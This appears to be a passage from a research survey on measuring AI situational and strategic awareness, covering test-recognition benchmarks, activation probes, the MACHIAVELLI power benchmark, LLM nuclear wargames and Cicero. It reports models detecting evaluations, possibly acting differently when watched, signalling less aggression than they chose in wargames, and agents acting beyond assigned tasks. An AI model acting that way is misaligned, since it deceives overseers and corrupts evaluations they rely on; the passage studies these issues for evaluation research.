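Memorisation is a more basic problem. Developers often train a model to state its name, its maker and its limitations, so a correct answer may be only recall. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, and three members of the team rated each study's validity. Situational awareness was the only property for which they judged the evidence to lean against current systems having it. The strongest study suggested that systems lack it, and the two studies that reported finding it had not separated self-knowledge from memorisation.

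They labelled the property "weakly implausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Stricter scoring would change the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". The verdict covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

### Recognising a test

The ability to tell a test from real use is one component of situational awareness, and it affects nearly every other evaluation. A model that can tell the difference might behave better because it is being watched, hide an ability, or do harm because it treats the test as a simulation in which nothing is real.

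To detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers read its written reasoning, probe its activations, or ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results from the first method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower bounds on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

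*EvalDetectBench* uses the third method. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark or from live use. The share of answers that say "evaluation" is the transcript's score:

P(eval) = (*v*₁ + … + *v_K*) / *K*,

where *K* is the number of questions and each *v* is 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment". The researchers then calculate the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting half. Suppose three evaluation transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two deployment transcripts score 0.6 and 0.2. The evaluation transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

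Across 746 transcripts, the AUROC of 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. The 12 did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Asking the question may itself make a model suspicious. If this raises all the scores equally, the order of the transcripts and the AUROC stay the same, but if it raises the scores of ambiguous conversations more, the result is biased. The wording of the question also affects the answer. On transcripts from a coding benchmark and a benchmark of office work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive for the interaction, but did so over 89% of the time when asked about the interaction's origin. The model might also answer dishonestly, which nobody has yet tested in this setting.

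The results also depend on which model appears in the transcripts. All the models tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use, and this factor explained 11.25% of the variation in scores in one experiment. The researchers correct for part of this. More fundamentally, *EvalDetectBench* measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted or acts differently as a result.

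In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models represented internally with what they wrote. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Choosing the best layer favors the probe, which did worse than chance at some layers.

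The models rarely wrote anything that showed awareness of a test. GPT-5.4 graded their answers from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers got 0. The correlation between these grades and the probe's ratings of how test-like the prompts were never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction in the activations. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations of four models towards "evaluation", the average grade rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, though a model that writes nothing about being tested may still represent the difference between tests and other prompts.

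### Power in text adventures

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests behaviour instead of knowledge. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player chooses from a list of actions. Annotators labelled what the choices involve, including ethical violations (such as deception, killing and theft), harm to other characters' well-being, and gains in power.

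The power score counts four things: physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being, and social influence. For *k* playthroughs of a game,

power = (1/*k*) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₜ* (physical + money + well-being + influence),

where *t* runs over the scenes of playthrough *i*. Suppose an agent collects 4 units in one playthrough and 2 in another, so that its average is 3. If an agent that chooses at random averages 2, the first agent's score is 150 on a scale where random play is 100.

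Mujtaba and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the games. One had trained on each game by reinforcement learning to collect points. Another had trained the same way but with an "artificial conscience", a model that predicts which actions are harmful and lowers their value. They also tested a language model, LLaMA 2 7B, which had no training on the games.

| Agent | Game points | Power | Harm to others' well-being | Ethical violations |
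|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained for points, with conscience | 27.65 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.84 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Language model told to act ethically | 12.39 | 99 | 101 | 97 |

The agent trained for points was much more ruthless than the language model, LLaMA, but this is weak evidence of restraint in LLaMA. LLaMA scored barely higher than random choices, so it probably did not know how to pursue any goal in these games. It is also a small model from 2023. A fair comparison would need a language model that plays well.

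The high power score does not show strategic awareness either. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that a given action in a given scene always leads to the same next scene. An agent that plays a game many times can therefore learn which choices earn points without any idea of why money or status is useful. The agent with a conscience earned 93% as many points with little more power than random play, so an agent could score well without most of the extra power.

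The score also doesn't account for how an agent gained its power. A character who inherits a throne because of the plot may score the same as one who schemed for it. Because the score is a total over scenes, an agent that survives longer has more chances to add to it. The score measures how much power a character gains in a story, so researchers would need other evidence to show that the agent sought that power to use it later.

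### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations come closer to testing whether a model uses its understanding of power. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early wargame study in which five language models chose from 27 preset options over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play a longer contest, with 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each model led one of two rival nuclear powers.

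On every turn, a model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, and forecast the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ. The possible actions formed a 30-step ladder from surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally a simulated accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

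| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Average forecast error, in points on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 149 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 swapped places in the ranking when the scenario had a deadline. With so few games, a split as uneven as either model's would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. A firmer finding is that no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even when it was losing.

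Payne's most useful evidence for strategic awareness is the gap between what models noticed and what they did. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted restraint and lost. Claude noted that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but it escalated sharply on the same turn. If these statements reflect what the models represented, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it, a failure that a quiz cannot detect.

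Payne's procedure required each model to assess its opponent, make a forecast and choose a signal separately from its action. The models decided what to write and when to bluff, but these required steps encouraged both the assessments and the deception. Payne therefore overstates the findings in reporting that the models attempted deception spontaneously and produced their strategic assessments unprompted.

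One of his main examples of deception is also doubtful, because GPT-5.2 did what it had signalled. After 18 turns of mostly restrained behaviour, it signalled a nuclear campaign at 725 on the ladder and then chose 725. A simulated accident raised the outcome to all-out war at 1,000. Claude's record is better evidence of deception. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels most of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled.

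*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the games were in English, and tests whether models are more restrained in other languages. A larger limitation for assessing strategic awareness is that the power at stake belongs to a fictional state. A model may reason well about deterrence because it was trained on a lot of text about the Cold War, yet never consider how it would itself benefit from more computing power or freedom from oversight. It may also recognise that the crisis is an exercise, in which case its readiness to use nuclear weapons is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

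Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks provided observational evidence beyond such simulations. This evidence lacks a control condition, because investigators cannot compare an incident with an otherwise identical run in which extra access would have been useless to the agent. They also hear about the cases that went wrong but seldom know how often an agent had the same opportunity and did not take it.

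### Modelling opponents in a game

Predicting an opponent's moves is weak evidence of strategic awareness. AlphaZero's search anticipates replies in chess but represents the opponent only as a source of moves. Diplomacy is a better test because players gain power through alliances and lose it when others unite against them. Cicero's planner and value function represent the consequences of gaining power within the game, and Cicero uses them to choose its orders.

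A test for broader strategic awareness would have to change what gives players power. Researchers could, for example, alter the rules of Diplomacy so that control of supply routes mattered more than supply centres, and check whether the system began to seek the routes without retraining. Cicero would probably fail, because its value function learned what positions are worth under the ordinary rules. A language model might pass, since it can read the new rules and has learned about power from history, politics and fiction as well as from games. That broader training also makes it much harder to separate what the model understands about the game from what it understands about the world.

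### Awareness within a domain

Matteucci and colleagues judged Gato's awareness within each of its domains rather than by Carlsmith's real-world standard. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) make a reasonable case for this approach in *Just aware enough*. They define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, and argue that any evaluation must suit the system's domain, much as researchers would not judge a crow and an octopus by the same tasks. They also want separate scores for different dimensions of awareness that predict how well a system will perform.

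This approach works well for deciding whether a delivery robot notices enough to do its job. But a high score inside a game doesn't help predict whether a system would seek power over people, which is the purpose of Carlsmith's definition. *Just aware enough* also uses a much wider notion of awareness, which doesn't have to involve power.

Even the domain-bound reading does not support Gato's high rating, because power plays little part in most of Gato's tasks. For example, Gato has nobody to influence or compete with when it stacks blocks with a simulated robot arm or controls a walking body. A few tasks, such as Atari boxing, have an opponent, but Gato could have copied its experts' responses without representing what an advantage would bring. Researchers could test this by putting Gato in a game where an initially useless item makes many later goals easier and no demonstration shows anyone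 picking it up.

If breadth does not count, Cicero should rank above Gato for strategic awareness, because its one domain is a contest for power and its planner demonstrably uses estimates of what gains and losses will lead to. This reverses their order in the Property X table. On Carlsmith's reading, Cicero qualifies no more than AlphaGo does. Gato may have learned something about real-world power from its text data, but no study has shown that it uses such knowledge when it acts.
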